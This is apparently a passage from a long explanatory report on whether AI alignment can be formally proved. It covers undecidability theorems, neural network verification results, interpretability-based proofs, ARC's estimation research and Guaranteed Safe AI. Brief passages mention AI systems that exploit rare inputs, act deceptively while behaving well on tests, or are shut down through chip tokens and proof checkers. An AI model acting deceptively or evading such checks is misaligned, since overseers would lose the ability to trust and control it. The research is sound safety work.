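This version needs a fully aligned AI for its second line. If no such AI were possible, alignment would be a trivial property, and a checker that always answered "no" would be correct. Rice's theorem therefore can't show that aligned AI is impossible, because it applies to alignment only if at least one aligned program exists.

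Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligence can run any program and that its input can be as complex as the state of the world. Containing it means stopping it whenever it would harm people and letting it act otherwise. They conclude that no algorithm can do this in every case, and that people will at best have a small but nonzero error rate when judging whether a machine is harmful.

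### One checker for everything, or one proof for one system

The forum post *Design implement and verify* points out that Rice's theorem makes friendliness undecidable, but that the same reasoning seems to rule out useful software of any kind, even a pocket calculator. A commenter gives the example of a program that adds two numbers, a and b. It runs a program T for a steps, then returns a + b − 1 if T has stopped and a + b otherwise, so it adds correctly only if T runs forever. No program can determine, for every T, whether T runs forever, so no program can recognize every correct adder. Engineers still build calculators that work because they choose a design they understand, which doesn't depend on an arbitrary program.

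The proof-checked strategy needs only one AI with a proof that it is safe. A proof checker can confirm that proof in finite time without deciding whether unproven systems are safe. Developers could automate the search with a program that goes through all possible proofs until it finds one that a candidate AI is safe. For some safe AIs the search would never end, but if the axioms are true and the specification is right, it would not approve an unsafe one. The errors that Alfonseca and colleagues expect can therefore all be cases in which developers decline to use a safe system.

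People can also prove important facts about a system that can run any program. Suppose a hospital connects the drug pump from earlier to a computer that runs whatever program the staff install, and that program chooses the doses. Nobody can predict in general what the program will request. But the pump ignores any request that would take the total above 100 units, so people can prove that the limit holds for every program without predicting what any of them will do. A dose limit is, however, far simpler than full alignment.

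Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers verify restricted kinds of programs, for example in train scheduling, but they think such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless against problems like epidemics, poverty and climate change. They may be right, but that is a judgment about engineering and doesn't follow from their theorem.

*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) disputes even their use of Rice's theorem, finding that the theorem can't in general settle whether a machine has a given trait. One reason for caution is that Rice's theorem is about the function a program computes, while harm also depends on what people have connected to the program's outputs. The combined-program argument avoids this difficulty by assuming a routine that harms people.

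### Finite machines and self-modifying ones

Turing's theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine with M bits of memory and no new input has at most 2<sup>M</sup> possible states. If it runs for more than 2<sup>M</sup> steps, it must have repeated a state, so it will loop forever. A checker could therefore find out whether the machine halts by running it for that long, but the wait would be impractically long for all but the smallest machines. A machine with just 300 bits of memory, less than 40 bytes, has about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> states, far more than the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe.

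Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that a fixed, finite system can be checked in principle. The paper argues that an AGI needs a guarantee for every finite configuration, since it may rewrite itself or move to other hardware. It then applies Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure.

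Trakhtenbrot's theorem also rules out only a method that works for every statement. Many individual statements, such as that a line of people always has someone at the front, have short proofs that cover every finite size. The pump's proof likewise covers request sequences of every length.

The paper's main theorem on self-modification is that no algorithm can decide, for every program x, whether x and its successor Φ(x) have the same safety status (both safe or both unsafe). Here Φ is the rule that turns each program into its successor. The theorem assumes that what the successor does depends only on what x does, and that Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. It also assumes that a program that never answers counts as unsafe and that Φ leaves it unsafe. The proof again applies Rice's theorem, here to the property of keeping the same safety status.

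Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even if people know the present program is safe, no algorithm can tell them whether the next one will be. This doesn't follow, and an example in the paper contradicts it. In the example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input. The successor that Φ produces answers no input except possibly 0, so it is never safe, and anyone who knows that the present program is safe also knows the next one won't be. The theorem holds here only because no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary present program is safe, but the conclusion assumes that people already know the present program is safe.

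The conclusion does hold for some other rules. Suppose the present AI's answer to input 0 is the number of a program, and the successor gives no answers until that program stops. Someone could know that the present AI is safe and still have no way to tell whether its successor will ever answer anything.

Developers don't have to choose a rule like that. If an AI rewrites itself only after proving that its successor is safe, and its axioms are true, it never turns a safe program into an unsafe one, and the theorem doesn't apply. Gumbau Mezquita concedes something similar for an AI limited to a small set of permitted changes, but points out that such an AI is less able to improve itself. Löb's theorem makes a useful rule of this kind hard to design, which is a more specific difficulty than undecidability.

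The paper also argues against having one AGI supervise another. A supervisor able to check everything an AGI might do must itself be an AGI, so it needs a supervisor too, and so on without end. A weaker supervisor can observe the AGI on only finitely many inputs, and some system will behave well on exactly those inputs and badly elsewhere.

That is a fair objection to testing, but a proof checker reads a proof about the code instead of observing behavior. It could confirm the pump's short proof in a moment, even if the program choosing the doses were far more capable than the checker. Gumbau Mezquita discusses a scheme of this kind, in which an AI must provide a proof of safety before it acts. This rules out safe actions whose proofs are too long or too complex. Gumbau Mezquita also grants that no universal theorem can settle how a particular system will behave.

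### Decidable but too slow

Even when a checker exists, it may take too long to be useful. Computer scientists sort problems into classes by how much time or memory they need as the input grows. Großmann collects several results about verification:

| What people want to verify | Class | What this means |
|---|---|---|
| Simple properties of ReLU networks, a common kind of neural network | NP-complete | A computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes" once it has it, but every known method can take exponential time to find that evidence |
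| Whether a finite-state system meets a specification of its behavior over time | PSPACE-complete | A moderate amount of memory is enough, but every known method can take exponential time |
| Simple properties of unique-hard-attention transformers | EXPSPACE-complete | Even the memory required can grow exponentially |

Exponential growth means, for example, that each additional bit of input doubles the work. The transformers in the table are a simplified version of the networks behind today's language models. Each of their attention steps uses a single position in the text, while real models blend information from many positions. The hardness of the first two problems depends on widely believed but unproved assumptions. Mathematicians have proved that no fast general method exists for the third.

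*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) gives a simple example of how such results arise. It starts with a logical formula with m variables, each true or false, and constructs an AI that acts safely when its input makes the formula true and unsafely when it doesn't. The AI is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2<sup>m</sup> inputs. Checking this is coNP-complete. One bad input proves the AI unsafe, but no known method can always confirm quickly that it is safe. Most computer scientists also believe that in any proof system, some always-true formulas have no short proof, which would mean that some perfectly safe AIs have no short proof of safety.

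These results describe the hardest cases, and other cases can be easy. For example, the formula "x or not x" is easy to prove even when it is part of an AI with a million other inputs. Großmann uses the results to argue against general guarantees, but says they don't imply that every restricted system or property is hard to verify.

Yao defends the focus on worst cases by arguing that a capable AI won't meet inputs at random but will look for the rare situations that let it achieve its goals at people's expense. This is a good reason to want a guarantee that covers every input. But the worst case in complexity theory is the AI that is hardest to verify, and developers can choose one that is easier to verify.

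Yao also claims that the hardness result covers AIs that are allowed to fail occasionally, such as once in a billion inputs. But the proof only works for tolerances below 2<sup>−m</sup>, where m is the input length in bits, and a tolerance that low allows no failures among the 2<sup>m</sup> possible inputs. One in a billion is below 2<sup>−m</sup> only if m is 29 or less, and a computer can test all 537 million inputs of 29 bits. The proof doesn't apply to longer inputs. By the rule of three, if every input is equally likely, about three billion random tests without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the AI fails on fewer than one in a billion of them.

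Another of Yao's theorems states that the safe settings of a ReLU network have measure zero, so a random choice of settings would have no chance of being safe. The proof is wrong. Yao tries to show that every safe network has unsafe ones nearby, but even then safe settings could make up almost all of the neighborhood. The proof also relies on the safety margin changing continuously, but this means that a network with margin to spare stays safe after any small enough change.

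For example, suppose a network multiplies an input between 0 and 1 by a weight w, and is unsafe if the result exceeds 1. The network is safe for every w between 0 and 1, a range with nonzero measure. Yao also sampled 50,000 simple policies at random and found 186 (0.372 percent) with a hazard probability below the paper's limit of 1 percent.

### Gödel's incompleteness theorems

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that if a theory is consistent, includes basic arithmetic and has axioms a computer can list, there are statements it can neither prove nor refute. He also proved that such a theory can't prove its own consistency. Gumbau Mezquita infers that for any suitable theory, some safe AGIs have no proof of safety. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that any sufficiently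 expressive AI will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways.

A safe AI that can't be proved safe in ZFC is easy to describe. One example is an AI that had a ZFC proof of safety before it was given an extra instruction to examine one possible ZFC proof each day and to harm people if it ever finds a valid proof that 0 = 1. If ZFC is consistent, the AI never finds such a proof and is safe, but ZFC can't prove that it is safe. Such a proof would require proving in ZFC that ZFC is consistent, which Gödel showed is impossible for a consistent ZFC.

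Developers can solve this problem by deleting the instruction. Gödel's theorem guarantees that some safe AIs cannot be proved safe in ZFC, but it gives no reason to think that every useful AGI is among them. An AI's safety could depend on a hard mathematical question by accident, much as the security of some encryption depends on whether factoring is hard. In that case, developers could look for a design that avoids the question.

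Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, proved in his doctoral thesis that very powerful prediction algorithms must be complex and that mathematical analysis can't discover them "due to Gödel incompleteness". Nintil's *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research* quotes the thesis and suggests that a similar argument might rule out provably Friendly AI, though it notes that Legg's earlier sketch of such an argument was not solid.

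A commenter replied that researchers could assume the AI is powerful and prove only that it would then be safe. They wouldn't need to prove that it predicts anything well. The post's author still saw a big gap between theorems about simple agents and a proof about a full AGI, but later became more optimistic about Friendly AI.

Rina Panigrahy and Vatsal Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, use unusual definitions to prove that no AI can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once. A safe AI never makes a false claim, although it may decline to answer. A trusted AI is one people assume is safe. An AGI can always match or exceed human ability.

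A program that asks the AI whether the program itself will ever stop shows how these conflict. If the AI answers, the program does the opposite of what the AI said, and if the AI declines, the program runs forever. A safe AI must decline, because either answer would be false. A person who assumes that the AI is safe can therefore conclude that the program runs forever, which solves a problem that the AI can't. The proof is sound, but an AI could fail to answer this question about itself and still do everything people want from an AGI. An AI that never makes a false claim could also do enormous harm, so this kind of safety is far from full alignment.

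### Building only from provable parts

Melo and colleagues agree that nobody can verify arbitrary AIs, and propose designing AIs to be provably aligned from the start. Developers would begin with a finite set of components, each proven to halt and be aligned, and combine them only through operations that preserve both properties. They could build infinitely many systems this way, each with a proof of both properties. Programming-language researchers do something similar when they design languages in which every program halts.

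This approach works well for halting. An ordinary feed-forward neural network performs a fixed amount of arithmetic, so it always halts, as does a chain of ten such networks. If the input has L bits, a checker could in principle try all 2<sup>L</sup> inputs. To avoid checking them all, Melo and colleagues add a judge, a program that decides whether each output is acceptable. When the judge rejects an output, the system gives a stock answer that the judge accepts. The system's final output therefore always satisfies the judge, even if the network's own output doesn't.

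Agents are harder to verify than a language model alone. A judge can inspect each of the model's replies, but an agent calls the model repeatedly and may never produce a final output to judge. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps. They also consider a utility function in which the penalty for elapsed time eventually exceeds any possible reward, though this works only if the AI tries to maximize that function.

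A step limit by itself makes an AI only slightly less general. A computer performing 10<sup>18</sup> steps a second would need about 30,000 years to reach a limit of 10<sup>30</sup>, so an AI under that limit could finish any task that people would wait for. But a limit that high doesn't make checking practical. Melo and colleagues want the number of possibilities to be closer to 2<sup>80</sup> than to 2<sup>1,000,000</sup>, and a machine with 2<sup>80</sup> states has only ten bytes of memory, so nobody could verify an AGI by listing its states. A proof would have to use the structure of the design, as the pump's proof does, and developers would have to give up any useful design whose structure they didn't understand well enough to write such a proof.

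Alignment is also harder to preserve than halting when components are combined. Connecting two drug pumps that each deliver at most 100 units preserves halting, but together they can give a patient 200 units and break the dose limit. Melo and colleagues do not give a set of components and operations that preserves full alignment and is sufficient to build an AGI.

Someone also has to define what the judge should accept, which Melo and colleagues call the main practical difficulty, and every situation needs an acceptable stock answer. A chatbot can decline to reply, but an autopilot can't safely do nothing in the middle of a landing. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting makes alignment decidable but doesn't guarantee it.

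### What remains possible

The theorems rule out a plan to build any AGI and then give it to a universal checker that always returns the right answer. They also make it risky to build first and look for a proof afterward, since a particular system may have no proof or only one that is far too long. *Design implement and verify* argues that there is no point in trying to verify "an arbitrarily complex, opaque blob after the fact." A commenter replied that big neural networks aren't arbitrary programs, because they have a lot of structure a verifier could use. The commenter also thought verification was possible if the verifier could sometimes answer "I don't know".

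Developers can still try to find one AGI design and a proof that it is aligned, which is what the proof-checked strategy requires. No theorem described here rules this out or shows that it is possible. Every design simple enough to be proved aligned might be too weak to count as an AGI, or so slow that a less careful competitor overtakes it.

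## Proofs about trained neural networks

The people who developed the proof-checked strategy pictured an AGI whose makers had designed each part, knew why it worked, and could turn those reasons into a proof. The leading AI systems are instead neural networks. Developers write a training program that adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the network performs well. Nobody chooses the individual numbers or knows what most of them are for.

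A mathematician can still describe a trained network exactly, as a fixed list of numbers and a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and other simple functions. But this description doesn't explain why the network works. The drug pump's proof was short because the programmer had put a running total in the code to enforce the limit. A network that had learned the same limit might spread the total over thousands of numbers, and someone would have to find the total before using it in a proof.

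Christiano (2026) writes in *Returning to ARC* that he can generate math problems at random and observe that GPT-5.6 solves most of them, but he can't calculate the model's success rate from its parameters. To him the model is "a giant black box of incomprehensible arithmetic."

### Pushing bounds through the layers

Programs that verify networks mostly do without such reasons. They start with a range for each input and calculate what range of values each layer can produce. Take a tiny network that turns a sensor reading *x*, between 0 and 1, into a motor speed *y*. It has two neurons that use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0:

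$$a = \text{ReLU}(x), \qquad b = \text{ReLU}(x - 0.5), \qquad y = a - b$$

The specification is that the speed never exceeds 0.6. Since *x* is between 0 and 1, *a* is between 0 and 1 and *b* is between 0 and 0.5. These ranges alone allow a speed as high as 1 − 0 = 1, so the verifier can't prove the limit. But *a* is 1 only when *x* is 1, and then *b* is 0.5. The ranges leave out this dependence of both neurons on the same reading.

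Better verifiers track formulas as well as ranges, and split the problem into cases. If *x* is at most 0.5, then *b* is 0 and *a* is at most 0.5, so the speed is at most 0.5. If *x* is more than 0.5, then *a* = *x* and *b* = *x* − 0.5, so the speed is exactly 0.5. The limit therefore holds for all the infinitely many possible readings.

Each neuron whose input might be positive or negative can double the number of cases to check, so the worst case takes exponential time. To avoid checking most of these cases separately, verifiers enclose such a neuron's output between two straight lines and adjust the lines to get the tightest bound. They split a neuron into its two cases only when that bound is too loose.

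### What verifiers proved in 2025 and 2026

An annual competition compares these tools on the same problems. Eight teams entered in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and eleven entered in 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tools again combined straight-line bounds with case splitting. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had these results on four of the problem sets:

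| Networks | Size | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, which classifies photographs | 138 million parameters | Small changes to an image don't change its label | Proved 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 2 or 3 layers | The same, for tiny images | Proved 123 of 200 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | Up to 1.8 million parameters | The same, for road signs | Proved 0 of 45, disproved 36 |
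| Sentence classifiers | 128 hidden neurons | All points in a region around a sentence and its rewordings get the right class | Proved 418 of 1,080, disproved 662 |

VGG-16 was the largest network. Each of its 18 properties concerns one photograph and allows changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 color values. Proving all 18 therefore gives no guarantee about any other photograph.

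The proofs about sentence classifiers come closest to establishing a safety property of a chatbot. One of these classifiers detects when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. However, a separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof covers only the small network that classifies the list.

Verifiers can prove more general properties when a network has few inputs. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs, and the properties checked cover whole regions of possible flight situations. Some of these proofs originally took days, but α,β-CROWN now completes many of them in about two seconds. Other networks in the competition must meet a safety condition in every state of a control system, but each state is only two to six numbers. Dividing each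 input into ten intervals gives 100,000 boxes to check for a network with five inputs, and 10<sup>150,528</sup> for one that takes a photograph as 150,528 inputs.

Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe a network that sorted small images into ten categories with 83.5 percent accuracy. For 66.0 percent of the images, α,β-CROWN could prove that the network's answer would stay correct if every color value, on a scale from 0 to 255, changed by up to 2. A similar network, trained to withstand changes of up to 8, was only 57.2 percent accurate, and the proofs covered 35.5 percent of the images.

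*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a test on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. For 40 percent of the samples, the method certified that changing the numbers representing the text by up to about 0.002 would not change the next word or word fragment that GPT-2 predicts. Replacing one word with another changes these numbers far more. The certificates also aren't proofs, because they rely on an approximate bound multiplied by a safety factor of 2. A factor of 1.5 would have certified 54 percent of the samples, but the researchers found false certificates when they checked it. They found none with a factor of 2.

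A model with a trillion parameters is about 7,000 times as large as VGG-16. Faster verifiers may reduce that gap, but the properties people want to prove about an AGI are a harder problem. For an image classifier, a small change to an image and keeping the same label can both be defined exactly. Nobody has a comparable definition of an AI that doesn't deceive people, and an AGI's inputs would include every conversation and document it might ever read.

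Verifiers also make mistakes. In the main part of the 2026 competition, the tool in fourth place gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one. ACT reported proving all 200 of the vision transformer properties, but the designers of that problem set had removed nearly all the cases with known counterexamples, so it could hardly expose false claims of proof. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, although computers round. People have to trust a large verifier until the tools are required to produce proofs that a small program can check, which Ladner and colleagues describe as a longer-term goal.

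### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Understanding how a network works might let a verifier check far fewer cases. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on 151 small transformers, each trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs are few enough to check every one.

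The researchers then worked out that each network had learned to give more weight to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of one, and to copy the number with the most weight. Because it copies a weighted average, a mixture of smaller numbers can't distort the result more than the worst of them could on its own. If the network is right on all the related sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other), it is also right on the original sequence.

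They wrote 102 proof strategies that used this explanation to different degrees. Three of them show the trade-off:

| Proof strategy | Guaranteed accuracy, on average | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also use how the network weighs and copies numbers | 70.2% | 2 million |

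The second strategy takes about four million times less arithmetic than the first and still gives a useful guarantee. The network might be wrong on up to 4.7 percent of inputs, or about 790,000 sequences. Such errors hardly matter when the task is to pick the largest number, but an AGI could do all its harm in the 4.7 percent of situations that a similar guarantee didn't cover.

The guarantee weakens because every explanation leaves small errors that look like random noise, and a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. Suppose there are 10,000 errors of 0.01, each equally likely to be positive or negative. If they are independent, they mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of about 1. A proof that can't rule out the worst case must allow for a total of 100. For networks that were almost always right, the crudest treatment of such errors reduced the guaranteed accuracy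 to about 0.0003 percent. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the noise in a network cancels. In a deep network, the noise would have many more layers in which to build up.

Follow-up papers appeared in 2024 and 2025. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using the method to grade explanations, because a better explanation gives a shorter proof or a tighter bound. To prove alignment this way, researchers would need an explanation of nearly everything a frontier model does, and they would have to replace accuracy with a mathematical score for good behavior.

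### Turning a network into a program

Tegmark's group at MIT wants to train neural networks to discover algorithms and then discard the networks. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a demonstration with his colleague Ziming Liu. They taught binary addition to a recurrent network, which reads its input step by step and keeps a memory. An automated tool then extracted the algorithm the network had learned and wrote it as Python code. The researchers used Dafny, a language for verified software, to prove that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including numbers far longer than any in the training data.

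The algorithm is the one children learn at school. At each position, it adds the two digits and the carry to get a total *t* between 0 and 3. It writes 1 if *t* is odd and 0 if *t* is even, and it carries 1 if *t* is at least 2. The total *t* always equals the digit written plus twice the new carry, so each step preserves the sum. The same kind of argument that proved the pump's dose limit then shows that the result is correct for numbers of any length.

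This proof doesn't cover the network, which might still get a very long sum wrong. That doesn't matter if people run the program instead, but they lose anything useful the network could do that the program leaves out.

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) apply their automated method to simple algorithms and call it a modest first step. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) examines attention, the mechanism that lets a language model relate the words in a text. Explaining one mechanism is still much easier than replacing a whole model.

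Tegmark expects most of a large language model's roughly trillion parameters to store facts, with only a small part holding the algorithms that people want to verify. If he's right, researchers could move the facts into a database and verify the rest. The proof's usefulness would then depend on the database being accurate, since a false entry could lead even a provably correct planner to a terrible plan.

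Some abilities may also have no compact algorithm. Addition has a short exact rule, but nobody knows one for judging whether a remark will offend someone. The shortest program that did this as well as a network might be as long as the network's list of parameters and just as hard to read. An algorithm extracted from an AGI would have to keep nearly all of the AGI's ability and have a structure clear enough to support a proof.

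### Estimating instead of proving

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded and now leads again, accepts less than certainty. Suppose a network gives a dangerous command only when two neurons are both active, and each is active for one input in a thousand. A proof that can't rule out the neurons always being active together can only show that the risk is at most one in a thousand. ARC's approach, called a heuristic argument, treats the neurons as independent until someone finds a connection, which gives an estimate of one in a million. If training has created a connection that nobody has noticed, the estimate could be a thousand times too low.

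In 2025 the Alignment Research Center narrowed its goal to outperforming random sampling, as *Competing with sampling* explains. Its researchers conjecture that for any type of network, some method of analyzing the parameters can estimate the network's average behavior at least as well as running it on random inputs.

The newest results support this for one simple type of network. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain layered networks, with random parameters. Their algorithm works through the network layer by layer, as a verifier does, but it tracks how the values are distributed rather than the limits of each value. It starts with the values' averages and how pairs of values vary together, and can add more complicated patterns for greater accuracy.

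A single neuron is enough to show the advantage. Suppose it computes ReLU(0.6*x*₁ + 0.8*x*₂), where the inputs are independent and follow a standard bell curve. Because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, the weighted sum also follows a standard bell curve, and the average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Calculating this doesn't require running the neuron, while estimating it by sampling, with a typical error of 0.01, would take about 3,400 runs.

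For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithm sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It did even better on rare events, estimating probabilities near one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30 percent while using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples would need. By the rule of three, 5,695 tests without a failure would only show that the failure rate is below about one in 1,900.

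The advantage shrinks in deeper networks. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The code is also often slower in practice because nobody has optimized it for hardware. The Alignment Research Center has since announced a public contest to improve the algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*).

A more important limitation is that these networks were untrained, with random parameters. Training creates the kind of dependencies that an independence assumption misses. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The harder inductive step would be to update the estimate each time training changes the network.

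If that worked, developers could look for deception in a model that behaved perfectly on every training input. They could also train a model directly to lower its estimated chance of catastrophe, even if no catastrophe occurred in training. Wu and colleagues used such estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes three other gaps. The researchers need a way to detect the connections that training creates and describe them to the estimator, but they don't yet fully understand a single nontrivial example. They have spent very little time on real-world inputs, which don't follow a bell curve. They also need a mathematical function that scores outcomes as good or bad, which the post calls the most neglected part of the plan.

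The post also explains why ARC wants to watch training instead of only examining the finished network. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could feasibly learn anything from its code except what it outputs. If a network's parameters hid an algorithm this well, no practical analysis of the finished network could reveal it, but a record of how training built the algorithm might. Advocates of proof therefore also have a reason to get involved in training, since they can't prove a network safe if they can't analyze it.

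Christiano thinks it is very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation. He thinks finding the explanation is more likely than not to be much harder than training the network. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI arrives at about 10 percent. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

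Even complete success would fall short of the proof-checked strategy, since an estimated risk of one in a billion could be wrong. But it would address the main weakness of testing, because a model couldn't lower the estimate just by behaving well on inputs that looked like tests. That would make it valuable to anyone willing to accept a small, well-estimated risk.

### AGI without neural networks

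Developers could avoid these difficulties by building AGI from parts they understood, as the early advocates imagined, but nothing suggests that this will happen soon. In 2016 Christiano guessed that transformative AI might consist of a large neural network with added memory and attention, trained by reward. Christiano considers that a good description of AI in 2026, and expects AI to change no more before it becomes broadly superhuman than it has in the past ten years. Anyone who started with a different method now would have to catch up with neural networks while other developers kept improving them.

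A different method wouldn't guarantee a proof either. A program with millions of hand-adjusted rules could be as hard to understand as a network.

Neural networks may be the most plausible route to an AGI with an understandable design. People could extract the AGI's algorithms from trained networks, or ask a network to write an ordinary program together with a proof. They wouldn't have to trust the network, but they would still need a specification of full alignment and a program capable enough to count as an AGI. In Tegmark's demonstration, the largest program extracted and proved correct so far performs addition.

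## Proving an AI's actions safe instead of the AI

In the main successor to the proof-checked strategy, people treat the AI as untrusted and use a plan, program or design from it only if it comes with a proof that the result will be safe. They no longer try to prove anything about what the AI wants, so they can check a plan for running a power grid, for example, without understanding the AI's trillion parameters.

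In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro start from the fact that proofs are much easier to check than to find. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, so finding one may take great intelligence, but a small program can check it quickly. However intelligent an AI becomes, it can't prove a false statement. People can therefore accept proofs from an AI they don't trust, as long as the axioms and the checker are sound.

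George Necula proposed proof-carrying code in a 1998 thesis. In this scheme, a computer receives a program together with a proof about what the program will do, and checks the proof before running it. Necula used this for simple properties, but Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend it to powerful AI and to physical machines. In their example, terrorists who use an AGI to design a virus would have to get past three safeguards. The chips in the data center won't run an AI that nobody has certified as safe, the DNA synthesizer won't make the virus without a proof that it is harmless, and the drones won't fly.

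People would decide on the specification with help from AI. The AI would find the algorithms and write the code and the proof, but not the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro expect most of the resulting programs to be ordinary code, not neural networks.

Proponents of this approach answer the objection that nobody can formally specify "Don't harm humans" by pointing out that many useful properties are much easier to state, such as "Nobody can log in to this computer without valid credentials". AI chips could require a steady supply of digital tokens, and a regulator could shut down an AI by withholding them. Proving that such a chip stops without tokens doesn't require a theory of human values.

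### Is a proof the only protection?

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that this is probably the only way to avoid catastrophe. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem (not his incompleteness theorems), which states that anything true in every situation the axioms allow has a proof. So if a safety property has no proof, the axioms allow some situation that violates it, and a powerful AGI may find and exploit that situation.

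The theorem is correct, but a situation the axioms allow may be impossible in reality. If engineers leave out the assumption that the drug pump never receives a negative request, they can't prove the 100-unit limit. But if the real pump has no way to enter a negative number, it is safe anyway, and only the description needs fixing. A proof of safety may also exist but be too long for anyone to find. The argument is a good reason to distrust an unproved system that a clever adversary will attack, but it doesn't show that every such system has a flaw.

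### World model, specification and verifier

Tegmark and Omohundro later joined a larger group that generalized this approach and named it Guaranteed Safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) divides it into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a guarantee that, if the world model is right, the AI meets the specification.

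In the formal definition, a policy π is a rule for choosing actions from past observations. For each state of the world and each action, the world model *m* gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, such as the probability of an accident. The verifier calculates or estimates ψ(π, *m*), and people use the AI only if the result falls in a range they have agreed to allow.

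The world model gives a set of distributions rather than one because people know the odds of some events but not others. Engineers may know how often a generator fails but have no idea how likely a customer is to do something strange. The model can instead list everything the customer might do, and the proof must cover the whole list.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if someone built it successfully:

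| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions hidden in the training data | None | No guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalize | Test templates with randomized details |
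| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Formal logic, with neural networks recognizing some human concepts | An automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification covers every possible world | Parts that AI writes and people audit | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
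| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains unchecked after a given time |
| 9 | – | – | A proved upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They think a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. Level 9 is enough for a formal proof, because people only have to understand the checker.

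The proof-checked strategy needs a specification at level 7, while Guaranteed Safe AI can start at level 3, with a specification that covers a few properties of one system. A system can also mix levels, using a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

Dalrymple and colleagues also require a specification that an AI could, at least in principle, satisfy completely, unlike a utility function that can always be increased. Once the chance of an accident is low enough, the AI has no reason to take extreme measures to reduce it further.

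Another reason they give for modeling the world instead of the AI's mind is that the world may be simpler. The rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. If a grid resembles chess in this respect, engineers could write down how it works even though they can't explain the AI that runs it.

### A power grid, from start to finish

Balancing Britain's electricity grid cost £7 billion in 2022/3, according to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, 2024), a British government research funder. AI could probably do it more cheaply, but the University of Oxford reports that grid operators won't adopt one promising kind of learned controller because it lacks safety guarantees. An invented town with a much simpler grid is enough to show how such a guarantee might work.

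The town has two generators, a large battery, and a reserve gas plant that takes half an hour to start. An AI makes money by charging the battery when electricity is cheap and selling when it is expensive. Every half-hour, it receives the battery level, the prices and a forecast of demand, then proposes how much energy to buy or sell at a steady rate. The danger is that it sells energy the town will need if a generator fails.

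Engineers write the following world model:

- Each generator produces 80 megawatts. It fails in any half-hour with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000, independently of the other.
- Demand can differ from the forecast by up to 10 megawatts, and the battery makes up the difference. The model gives no probabilities for these errors, so the proof must cover all of them.
- If a generator fails, trading stops and the battery replaces it until the gas plant starts. The gas plant never fails, and it can replace one generator and handle forecast errors.
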